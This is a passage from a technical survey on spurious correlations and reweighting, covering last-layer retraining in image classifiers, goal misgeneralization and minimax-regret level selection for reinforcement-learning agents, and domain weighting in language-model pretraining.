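Many researchers assumed that methods such as group DRO worked by giving a network better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks in several ways and then refitting every network's last layer on the same kind of balanced held-out set, so any remaining difference had to come from the features. They compared ERM, loss weights based on group size or class size, and group DRO on the four usual datasets and two harder ones, FMOW (satellite images of buildings and land from different regions) and a set of chest X-rays. The X-ray training images had no group labels, so they could use only ERM and class weights there.

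On Waterbirds, refitting the final layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After refitting, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the datasets. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from refitting, except on FMOW, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images. Group DRO had apparently already found a nearly optimal final layer, which accounts for most of its advantage over ERM.

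Early stopping and L2 regularization, two of the remedies from the previous section, also seem to act largely on the final layer. On several datasets, the worst-group accuracy of weighted networks fell late in training. Refitting the final layer restored it to about the level of networks trained with early stopping, so the features still contained the necessary information. On CelebA, networks with no L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about five points below the best, and the highest afterwards. FMOW was the only dataset where an L2 penalty seemed to improve the features.

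The choice of architecture and pretraining mattered more than robust training. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on each of the two harder image datasets. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting the final layer rose almost linearly with average accuracy on the training distribution. With ConvNext Large, a bigger convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, refitting reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The Waterbirds result was about six points above that of the smaller ResNet-50, while robust training added one or two points at most. Vision transformers showed no special advantage over convolutional networks.

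Some of these models did nearly as well without training on the target data. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted a final layer to the features of a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. For one ConvNext Large model, training raised the result only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Its pretraining data included many of the Waterbirds species as classes, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a training method produces better features. The other datasets are more informative because training on them improved the features of every model tested. On CelebA, training also made gender harder to decode from the features of many of the models, so ordinary training can weaken a shortcut feature as well as strengthen the intended one.

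These results still hold for fine-tuned networks on the standard benchmarks. Later work has removed the need for group labels in the refitting set, explained more simply why refitting helps, and found cases where refitting only the last layer isn't enough.

### Retraining without group labels

Automatic feature reweighting drops the balanced set and uses the first model's mistakes to choose weights. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, split the training data at random, train a network with ERM on 80% of it until it converges, and refit the last layer on the remaining 20%. Each held-out example gets the weight

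μᵢ ∝ β_y exp(−γ p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label and γ sets how strongly to favor examples on which it does badly. β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class, so it balances the classes. The new final layer minimizes

Σ μᵢℓᵢ + λ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where ℓᵢ is the usual loss, φ is the new layer's parameters and φ̂ is the old layer's. The second term keeps the new layer close to the old one.

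When two examples of the same class have p̂ of 0.95 and 0.05, γ = 4.4 gives the second about 52 times the weight of the first. Since p̂ lies between 0 and 1, the ratio within a class cannot exceed exp(γ), which is about 81 here. Exponential weights based on the loss have no such cap.

The split is essential because, by the end of training, the first model gives the correct label a probability close to 1 on nearly every training example, so weights based on those examples would be almost equal. Held-out examples can still be used to identify the groups it handles badly. The first model can therefore train to convergence, whereas Just Train Twice has to stop training its first model early. The second stage takes less than a minute if the program stores the features, because it doesn't have to run the extractor again.

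On Waterbirds with γ = 4.4, the two majority groups got 23% and 31% of the weight, and the two minority groups got 15% and 31%. Minority images make up 5% of the training data, so the weights come close to balancing the groups without group labels. But a fifth of Waterbirds should contain only about 48 minority images, and these get 46% of the weight. The penalty for moving away from the old layer limits how closely the new layer can fit so few images.

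Qiu and colleagues still use group labels in a validation set to choose the settings. The weights also don't separate minority images from mislabelled ones, which explains why accuracy fell sharply when Jo and colleagues flipped labels.

### Why refitting on held-out data helps

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set had the same group imbalance as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". If this were true, refitting itself would reduce reliance on the shortcut, whatever data it used.

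In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested a possible explanation based on neural collapse, a tendency late in training for the features of a class's training examples to converge on the class average. Most landbirds in Waterbirds are on land, so the landbird average would mostly reflect landbirds on land, and the final layer would be biased towards them. Held-out examples don't collapse in the same way, so a new final layer fitted to them might approach the maximum-margin boundary and ignore the shortcut.

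The results supported neither part of the explanation. Collapse was measured as the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages, which goes to zero as the features collapse. The ratio stayed well above zero on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and was similar on training and held-out examples. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3 for every group in Waterbirds, close to zero in CivilComments, and somewhat higher in the other two datasets, at up to about 0.5.

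The balance of groups in the held-out set was the explanation that fitted the results. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the ERM networks the examples that the other networks used for refitting. Refitting clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced.

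At a given group balance, refitting only the final layer did about as well as training the whole network, which is further evidence that group balance mainly affects the final layer. The results were almost identical on CivilComments, close on Waterbirds, and less close on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always the best target.

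The earlier study's gains from refitting the final layer came from its choice of data and baseline. On Waterbirds, it refitted on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images. On CelebA and CivilComments, its ERM baseline used class upsampling, which works badly for training whole networks on those datasets, so the baseline was easy to improve on. When Hill and colleagues used the same group imbalance for training and refitting, with no class balancing, refitting was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets.

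They explain automatic feature reweighting in the same way. The held-out set has the same imbalance as the training set, but the weights raise the minority groups' share of the loss, so the final layer effectively trains on more balanced data. With γ = 0, only the class weights remain and the method becomes class-balanced retraining. This explanation is based mainly on the formula, but the group totals on Waterbirds support it.

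Hill and colleagues also found that refitting the final layer can repair a badly weighted network. On CelebA, networks that had failed with class upweighting matched the best class-balanced ERM network after they were given a new class-balanced final layer, so the poor weighting had evidently left the useful features intact. Fitting only a linear layer on fixed features also avoids some, but not all, of the instability that weights cause in full training. Refitting on CelebA worked better when the groups were balanced by discarding examples than by repeating or upweighting them. With few held-out examples, the best weights also depend on the number of features, which the correction in the previous section accounts for.

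The balance of the held-out data matters more than refitting the final layer itself. Someone who can collect only a few group labels can use them for a small held-out set, as long as the extractor has learned the intended feature.

### When the last layer is not enough

A final layer can change how much weight a feature gets, but it can't separate the things the feature responds to. If a single feature responds to both the bird and the background, any weight on it brings in both. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert looked for such features in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). In the training data, 46% of the benign images show a colored patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. There were no real malignant images with patches to test on, so they pasted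 patches onto some of the malignant images.

| Group | ERM | Deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 64.4% to 77.7%. Accuracy rose a great deal on malignant images but fell 17 points on benign images without patches, which became the new worst group.

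Le and colleagues then examined individual features with heatmaps that show which parts of an image activate them. Some features responded to the lesion alone, and refitting kept many of these. Others responded to patches or the edges of the image, and refitting set their weights to zero. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Refitting kept some of these mixed features, so patches could still affect the classifier. The researchers warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

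The accuracies are weaker evidence of reliance on the patch. Under ERM, pasting a patch onto a malignant image made almost no difference to accuracy, so most of the original weakness on malignant images may come from having over seven times as many benign images as malignant ones. After refitting, both groups with patches did better than those without, which would be unexpected if the model simply treated a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The model may have been able to tell the pasted patches from the real ones.

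The extractor may also discard a useful feature before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) give the new linear classifier features from every layer. They fit it on group-balanced data with a penalty that favors dropping whole features, keep the features with the largest coefficients, and fit a second classifier to those. As a separate extension, they tried adjusting the scale and shift parameters of the network's batch normalization layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

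| Dataset | Last layer only | Normalization parameters | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.8 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 86.0 | 85.5 | 88.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 | 53.6 | 69.7 |

Using features from every layer instead of only the last improved results on CelebA but worsened them on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 was about the size of the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so there is little sign that earlier layers held much information that the last one had lost. When Hameed and colleagues selected features with unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because simple shortcuts are easy to read there. Adjusting the normalization parameters did worse than refitting the last layer on all three datasets, so changing more of the network doesn't automatically help.

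Kirichenko and colleagues' results on texture show a clearer limit to refitting only the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. Shape bias measures how often a model follows the shape when the two conflict. A standard ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.4%. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The retrained network must have learned shape features that the original lacked or encoded weakly. The gap was much smaller when both methods used a mixture of ordinary and altered images. Refitting the last layer then gave a shape bias of 30.6%, and training the whole network gave 34.7%.

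### Whitening the features

A refitted layer can also rely on the shortcut if the shortcut feature has larger values than the intended one. Suppose the background feature is +5 or −5 and the body feature is +1 or −1. Getting a score of 1 from the background takes a coefficient of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the squared length of the final layer's parameters. Getting it from the body takes a coefficient of 1, which adds 1, or 25 times as much. A maximum-margin classifier has the shortest parameters that fit the data, so it tends to rely on the background.

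Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generalize this argument. (A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features.) They describe the features by uncorrelated directions, each with a variance λ_k, and write v_k for how much the classifier relies on direction k after all the directions have been scaled to the same variance. The squared length of the original parameters is then

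Σ v_k²/λ_k

A direction with a large variance needs only a small weight, so relying on it adds little to the sum of squared weights. L2 regularization penalizes the same sum, so it also favors these directions. Whitening removes this preference by centering the features and rescaling every direction to a variance of 1 before fitting. Standardizing each feature separately isn't enough, because it leaves the correlations between features in place. When there are few examples, some estimated variances are close to zero and dividing by them inflates noise, so Holstege and colleagues use adjusted estimates.

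In one experiment, class-balanced linear probes were fitted to the features of networks already fine-tuned on Waterbirds, CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with the original features, and by 23.6 points compared with standardized ones. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Whitening required no group labels.

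Whitening only rotates and rescales the features, so it adds no information about the bird. The gain on Waterbirds must therefore come from how the probe uses the existing features, which supports the view that the final layer is the main problem on this dataset. It also means a low score from an ordinary probe can understate what the features contain.

Adding whitening to methods that already rebalance the data helped less. It improved deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. Adding it to a third method, which removes suspect features before refitting, lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. Whitening is meant for cases where the shortcut varies more than the intended concept. When the intended concept varies more, whitening can make the classifier rely more on the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues suggest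 that negation words, the shortcut in MultiNLI, may not have the large variance that whitening requires.

### Training from scratch and harder concepts

Most of this evidence comes from pretrained networks, which already had good general-purpose features. Izmailov and colleagues used only pretrained networks when they compared ERM with weighted training and group DRO. When they instead trained a ResNet-50 with ERM from random initialization and refitted its final layer, its worst-group accuracy was far below that of pretrained networks on Waterbirds and FMOW. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, which has many more training images than Waterbirds.

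Kirichenko and colleagues tested small, non-pretrained networks on images called Dominoes. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is an easy shortcut. The bottom half is the intended feature and always matches the label. It shows a 7 or a 9 in one version, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the hardest.

When the top half agreed with the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% in all three versions, so the networks followed only the shortcut. A new final layer, fitted to balanced images, could still classify the bottom half well for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. When the top half agreed with the label in 99% of the training images, a new final layer could classify the bottom half in all three versions with close to the best accuracy the networks could reach without the shortcut.

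Another test was to black out the top half of each image, which is the same idea as the grey backgrounds in Waterbirds. The test is less reliable here because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may classify a black half as a 1. Refitting on balanced images avoids this problem.

The hardest version is the clearest case in which the last layer lacked the intended feature, a problem that refitting that layer can't fix. This failure required both a perfect shortcut and a much harder concept. Changing 1% of the training images was enough to prevent it, so when a network learns its features from scratch, it's worth including some counterexamples in the first stage of training as well as in the held-out set.

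Giving those counterexamples more weight might help further, as the earlier theory of learning order suggests for rare classes. But neither the Dominoes experiment nor the comparisons by Izmailov and colleagues tested example weights in networks trained from scratch. It is still unknown whether weights can make such a network learn a hard concept it would otherwise miss.

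## Reweighting the training levels of a reinforcement-learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and training adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) so that it collects more reward. In many experiments, a program generates an endless supply of levels, such as mazes with different walls. Reweighting then means changing how often the agent trains on each kind of level. If two goals call for the same behavior in nearly every level, the rewards carry little information about which goal the designer intended, just as most of the bird photographs carry little information about whether to classify by the bird or by its background.

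### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

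This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct throughout. Running to the end is a proxy goal, the counterpart of a shortcut in classification. To identify the proxy more precisely, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of some levels permeable. The agent reached that wall 114 times and each time passed through it and continued to the right, so "move right" describes its behavior better than "go to the wall".

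The share of coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The agent did 3.63 percentage points better than the baseline, but the paper suggests this may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

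Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to skip the coin in testing, and larger shares helped more. But the 2% figure comes from one game, and the variety of the levels also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues saw less transfer in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near one corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

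### Distinguishing levels and regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) frame this as a problem about the distribution of levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a constant C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal. A CoinRun level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing. A policy that is optimal for the proxy loses no reward on non-distinguishing levels, however often the agent plays them.

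Write V(π; L) for the return of policy π on level L, which is its expected total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. The policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

G(π; L) = max V(π′; L) − V(π; L), where the maximum is over all policies π′

The standard way to train on generated levels is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. It is therefore the counterpart of ERM. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the policy's highest regret on any level. Its closest counterpart in classification is group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study regret under reweightings of the training distribution in supervised learning.

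Regret is a better guide than low return to which levels to train on, because some levels are impossible. If walls cut the agent off from the cheese, every policy has zero return but also zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting levels by low return. In one environment, about 80% of the levels selected under most training mixtures were unsolvable, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels.

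### Why rare levels matter more under regret

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy whose average training return is within ε of the best pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. That policy's average return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible, where β is the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing.

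The theorem holds because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. The theorem shows only that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training. Whether training produces it depends on which of the nearly optimal policies the network and the algorithm tend to produce.

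By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on every deployment distribution over the same levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. Neither α nor the proxy appears in the result.

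For example, suppose that 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that follows the proxy gets the full reward of 1 on ordinary levels and nothing on distinguishing ones, while an agent that goes for the coin fails 5% of the time on every level.

| Policy | Return on ordinary levels | Return on distinguishing levels | Average return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
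| Goes for the coin, 5% failures | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Following the proxy loses only 1% of the average reward, so the agent that runs to the end would score higher under domain randomization, while the one that goes for the coin scores higher under minimax regret. For the coin-seeking agent to score higher on average too, distinguishing levels would have to make up more than 5% of training, which requires a relative weight above about 5.2. The formula from the bird example gives the same weight. A perfect coin-seeking agent would score higher on both measures, so the danger comes from rare distinguishing levels combined with imperfect training.

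The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some levels the coin is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so a policy could lose up to 0.5 on ordinary levels without raising its worst-case regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall because the selection algorithm keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall. The paper proposes a refined objective and an algorithm for it that keeps learning on the other levels.

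### Mazes, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three environments, each a 13-by-13 maze with a mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which domain randomization stopped producing agents that pursued the proxy.

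| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The agent earns reward by reaching the cheese in the first two environments and by opening chests in the third. Opening a chest uses up one key, so collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful. The classification of levels is approximate, especially in Keys and Chests, where it depends on the layout.

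The regret-based methods belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses or builds the training levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced the minimax-regret version. The two methods in these experiments store 4,096 levels in a buffer and repeat the following steps, although not always in this order:

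1. Generate new levels from the training mixture and estimate the current agent's regret on them, without training on them.
2. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret in the buffer.
3. Train the agent on levels from the buffer, and update their regret estimates.
4. Make small random changes to the levels just used, such as adding a wall, and add the new versions to the buffer if their estimated regret is high.

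Robust prioritized level replay uses the first three steps. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds the fourth, because random generation rarely produces useful levels when levels can differ in many ways. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese or altered the number of keys and chests, so it could make variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

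Each method ran with two estimates of regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's current average return. The first estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level as the best possible return. The second calculates the best possible return exactly, from the shortest path to the cheese or by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests. Few real tasks would allow this calculation.

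### What the experiments found

When distinguishing levels made up a small share of the training levels, agents trained with domain randomization did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. This pattern indicates goal misgeneralization rather than a lack of skill.

Regret-based selection usually drew distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training mixture, and the agents generalized better as a result. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer, whereas domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three environments at every share above zero, including 0.001%. Based on the published settings, an ACCEL run in one of the cheese environments generates roughly 1.6 million new levels, so only about 16 of them would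 be distinguishing at that share. ACCEL can use so few in large part because it makes variants of them.

The regret-based runs took about twice as long, because the agent also had to play levels it didn't train on. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. On Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. The agent gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares it still did worse than most regret-based runs did after 200 million steps.

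The share that domain randomization needs also depends on how easy the proxy is to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observations encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When both were encoded once, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. So there is no reason to expect the 2% from CoinRun, or the 10% from two of these mazes, to carry over to another task.

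Regret-based selection failed in several cases. Most versions no longer found enough distinguishing levels once the share of such levels fell below a threshold, and replay with the cruder regret estimate was the least robust. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some agents did well in most positions but failed in others.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the cruder estimate did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3, but the agent's highest return so far and its current average are both 1. The estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2, so the algorithm does not prioritize the level. High returns are hard to reach by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate was probably too low on many distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's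 flexibility made the problem worse, since the same biased estimates guide its edits.

All these results come from small mazes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is broader, with over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. It notes that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final behavior.

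### What regret-based training needs

The first requirement is a source of distinguishing levels. When the training mixture had none, agents trained with the main versions of replay and ACCEL pursued the proxy, consistent with the earlier rule that no weighting can replace a missing example. ACCEL succeeded without them in the mixture only when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Someone has to build a generator or editor that can produce distinguishing levels, but no one has to label them or know the proxy in advance.

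The reward also has to be correct on those levels. A reward designed with ordinary levels in mind may be wrong on unusual ones, and regret-based selection could then concentrate training on the levels where the reward is wrong. Wrong labels cause a similar problem for group DRO. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward and leave uncertain rewards to future work.

A usable estimate of regret may be the hardest requirement to meet in practice. *TRACED* (2025) explains that the best policy is unknown in complex environments, so existing methods rely on substitutes for true regret. One compares current returns with the highest so far. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the predictions of the critic, a network that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted high reward at the end of a level whether or not a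 coin was there. An agent that skipped the coin would then do worse than predicted, so positive value loss could be low where true regret is high.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the practical estimates of regret they examined tracked success rate instead, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. They proposed selecting levels the agent solves sometimes but not always. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same idea, scoring a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate.

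This score doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it may be a poor guide to goal misgeneralization. If an agent always runs past the coin on a distinguishing level, p is 0 and so is the score, even though the regret is the full reward. If the agent hits the coin by accident 10% of the time, the score is 0.09, well below the 0.25 for an ordinary level it solves half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of selection as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. It could still work where accidental successes are common, as in CoinRun.

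## Reweighting in language-model training

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text from sources such as web pages, books and code. Without reweighting, the proportions of these sources mostly reflect how much of each is available. A designer can change how much each kind of text counts, just as they can change how often an agent plays each kind of level. Most people who reweight text want better benchmark scores, and few experiments test whether the model learns an intended concept instead of a shortcut.

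### Three levels of weighting

The training loss is an average over tokens, and each token belongs to a document, which belongs to a source or domain. A weight can apply at any of these levels:

weighted loss = Σ a_k b_d c_t ℓ_t / Σ a_k b_d c_t

Both sums run over all tokens. ℓ_t is the loss on token t, c_t is the token's own weight, b_d is the weight of its document and a_k is the weight of its domain.

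Domain weights are the easiest to choose because there are only a few of them. Designers usually apply them by sampling some domains more often. Document weights can favor some pages within a domain. Filtering is the extreme case, where each document gets a weight of 0 or 1.

Token weights can favor some parts of a document over others. The simplest are masks, which give zero weight to tokens the model shouldn't learn to produce, such as the user's question in a fine-tuning example. A designer could also give more weight to tokens that the model predicts much worse than a reference model does.

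The loss is an average over tokens, so a document of 2,000 tokens counts 20 times as much as one of 100 tokens with the same weight. Dividing each document's weight by its length makes documents count equally.

### Whether the weights fade

The effect of weights fades when a classifier keeps training after it fits every example. Pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on general text, usually ends well before that point. The model sees most of the text about once, and its loss can't reach zero because a sentence can continue in many ways.

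Suppose the same opening words lead to "dog" in 60% of documents and to "cat" in 40%. The model reaches its lowest possible average loss, 0.67, by predicting 60% and 40%. If the "cat" documents have a weight of 3, the best prediction for "cat" becomes 67%. The weights keep this effect however long training lasts, as they do for a classifier whose data aren't separable.

Domain weights are different if the model can tell the domains apart. The best predictions for computer code don't conflict with those for novels, so a large enough model with enough data could learn both under any positive weights. Domain weights then matter only because model size, data and training time are limited.

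This argument is inferred from theory and the classifier experiments, and there is little direct evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that weighting the domains in its training data raised its average score on five benchmarks by 5.9 points after 120 billion tokens and by 7.8 points after 240 billion. The benefit didn't fade between these two points, but it could still fade with longer training. Fading seems more likely when a model trains on a small source hundreds of times or is fine-tuned on the same examples for many epochs, because it could then memorize the data.

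### Temperature sampling

The usual way to set domain shares from their sizes is temperature sampling. If domain k has n_k tokens, its share of training is

share_k ∝ n_k^α

The temperature is 1/α, and a higher temperature makes the shares more equal. The earlier count-based weights give the same shares when γ = 1 − α. The table shows a training run of 100 billion tokens on two languages, one with 99 billion tokens of text and the other with 1 billion.

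| α | Small language's share | Passes through its text | Passes through the large language's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 20.1% | 20.1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

Lowering α gives the small language more influence but requires repeating its text. The rule also depends only on size. Galician is close to Portuguese, so text in one probably helps the model with the other, while Basque has no known living relatives. Two languages with the same amount of text may therefore need different shares.

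### Learning the shares with a small model

DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the shares by training small models first:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At each step, calculate each domain's excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss.
3. Multiply each domain's share by an exponential of its excess loss, as in group DRO, and rescale the shares to add up to 1.
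4. Average the shares over the proxy's training run, and train the large model on data in those proportions.

Excess loss plays the same role here as regret does for a reinforcement-learning agent. Suppose the proxy model's loss is 4.0 on web text and 2.5 on code, while the reference model's losses are 3.9 and 2.0. Group DRO would favor web text because the proxy's loss is higher there. DoReMi would favor code because its excess loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for web text. Subtracting the reference loss adjusts for web text being harder to predict.

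DoGE, by Fan and colleagues, asks instead how much training on one domain helps with the others. Its proxy updates the shares as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient g_i of the proxy's loss on each domain i.
2. Give each domain the score W_i = g_i · Σ_j g_j, where the sum covers all the domains.
3. Multiply the domain's share α_i by exp(ηW_i/μ), where η is the step size and μ limits how fast the shares change, and rescale the shares to add up to 1.
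4. Update the proxy with the domains' gradients weighted by their new shares, and repeat.

The score is like Ren and colleagues' gradient alignment, with all the domains together as the trusted set. One weakness is that the sum includes the domain's own gradient. If three domains have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), their scores are 2, 2 and 9. The third domain gets the highest score even though training on it doesn't help the other two.

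Something like this seems to have happened in *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025), which applied DoGE to six languages, with web text and Wikipedia as separate sources for each. In a proxy with 250 million parameters, Basque, the language least like the others, ended up with 50% of the weight and Catalan with 4.4%. Once a source's weight fell close to zero, the proxy also received almost no more data from it, so the weight couldn't recover.

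XDoGE adds a minimum share of 2% for each of the 12 sources and takes the difference from the sources above the minimum. In the largest proxy model, this cut Basque's share from 44.5% to 16.4% and left every language with 14% to 19%. The result is close to equal sampling, the simplest mixture, which would give each language 16.7%.

The benefits for full-size models were correspondingly small. Lacunza and colleagues trained models from scratch with equal shares and with two sets of learned shares. The smallest models averaged 39.6% accuracy across benchmarks with equal shares, and 40.5% and 39.7% with the two learned sets. The largest models, with 900 million parameters, did slightly better with equal shares (40.0%) than with either learned set (39.6% for both).

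Learned shares worked a little better for further training of existing models. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 45.0% before the extra training, 45.2% after training with learned shares, and 44.9% after training with equal shares. These differences are statistically significant according to Lacunza and colleagues, but they would matter little in practice.

In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared DoReMi with natural proportions and with ODM, which keeps adjusting the proportions while the full-size model trains. They used each method to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion or 30 billion tokens. The table gives the average loss per token on all the evaluation text and on three of its seven domains.

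| Training tokens | Method | All domains | Common Crawl (web) | GitHub (code) | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | Natural proportions | 4.22 | 4.28 | 2.64 | 3.55 |
| 6 billion | DoReMi | 4.13 | 4.11 | 3.42 | 4.00 |
| 6 billion | ODM | 4.24 | 4.33 | 2.70 | 3.70 |
| 30 billion | Natural proportions | 3.58 | 3.72 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| 30 billion | DoReMi | 3.56 | 3.73 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| 30 billion | ODM | 3.43 | 3.60 | 2.26 | 2.71 |

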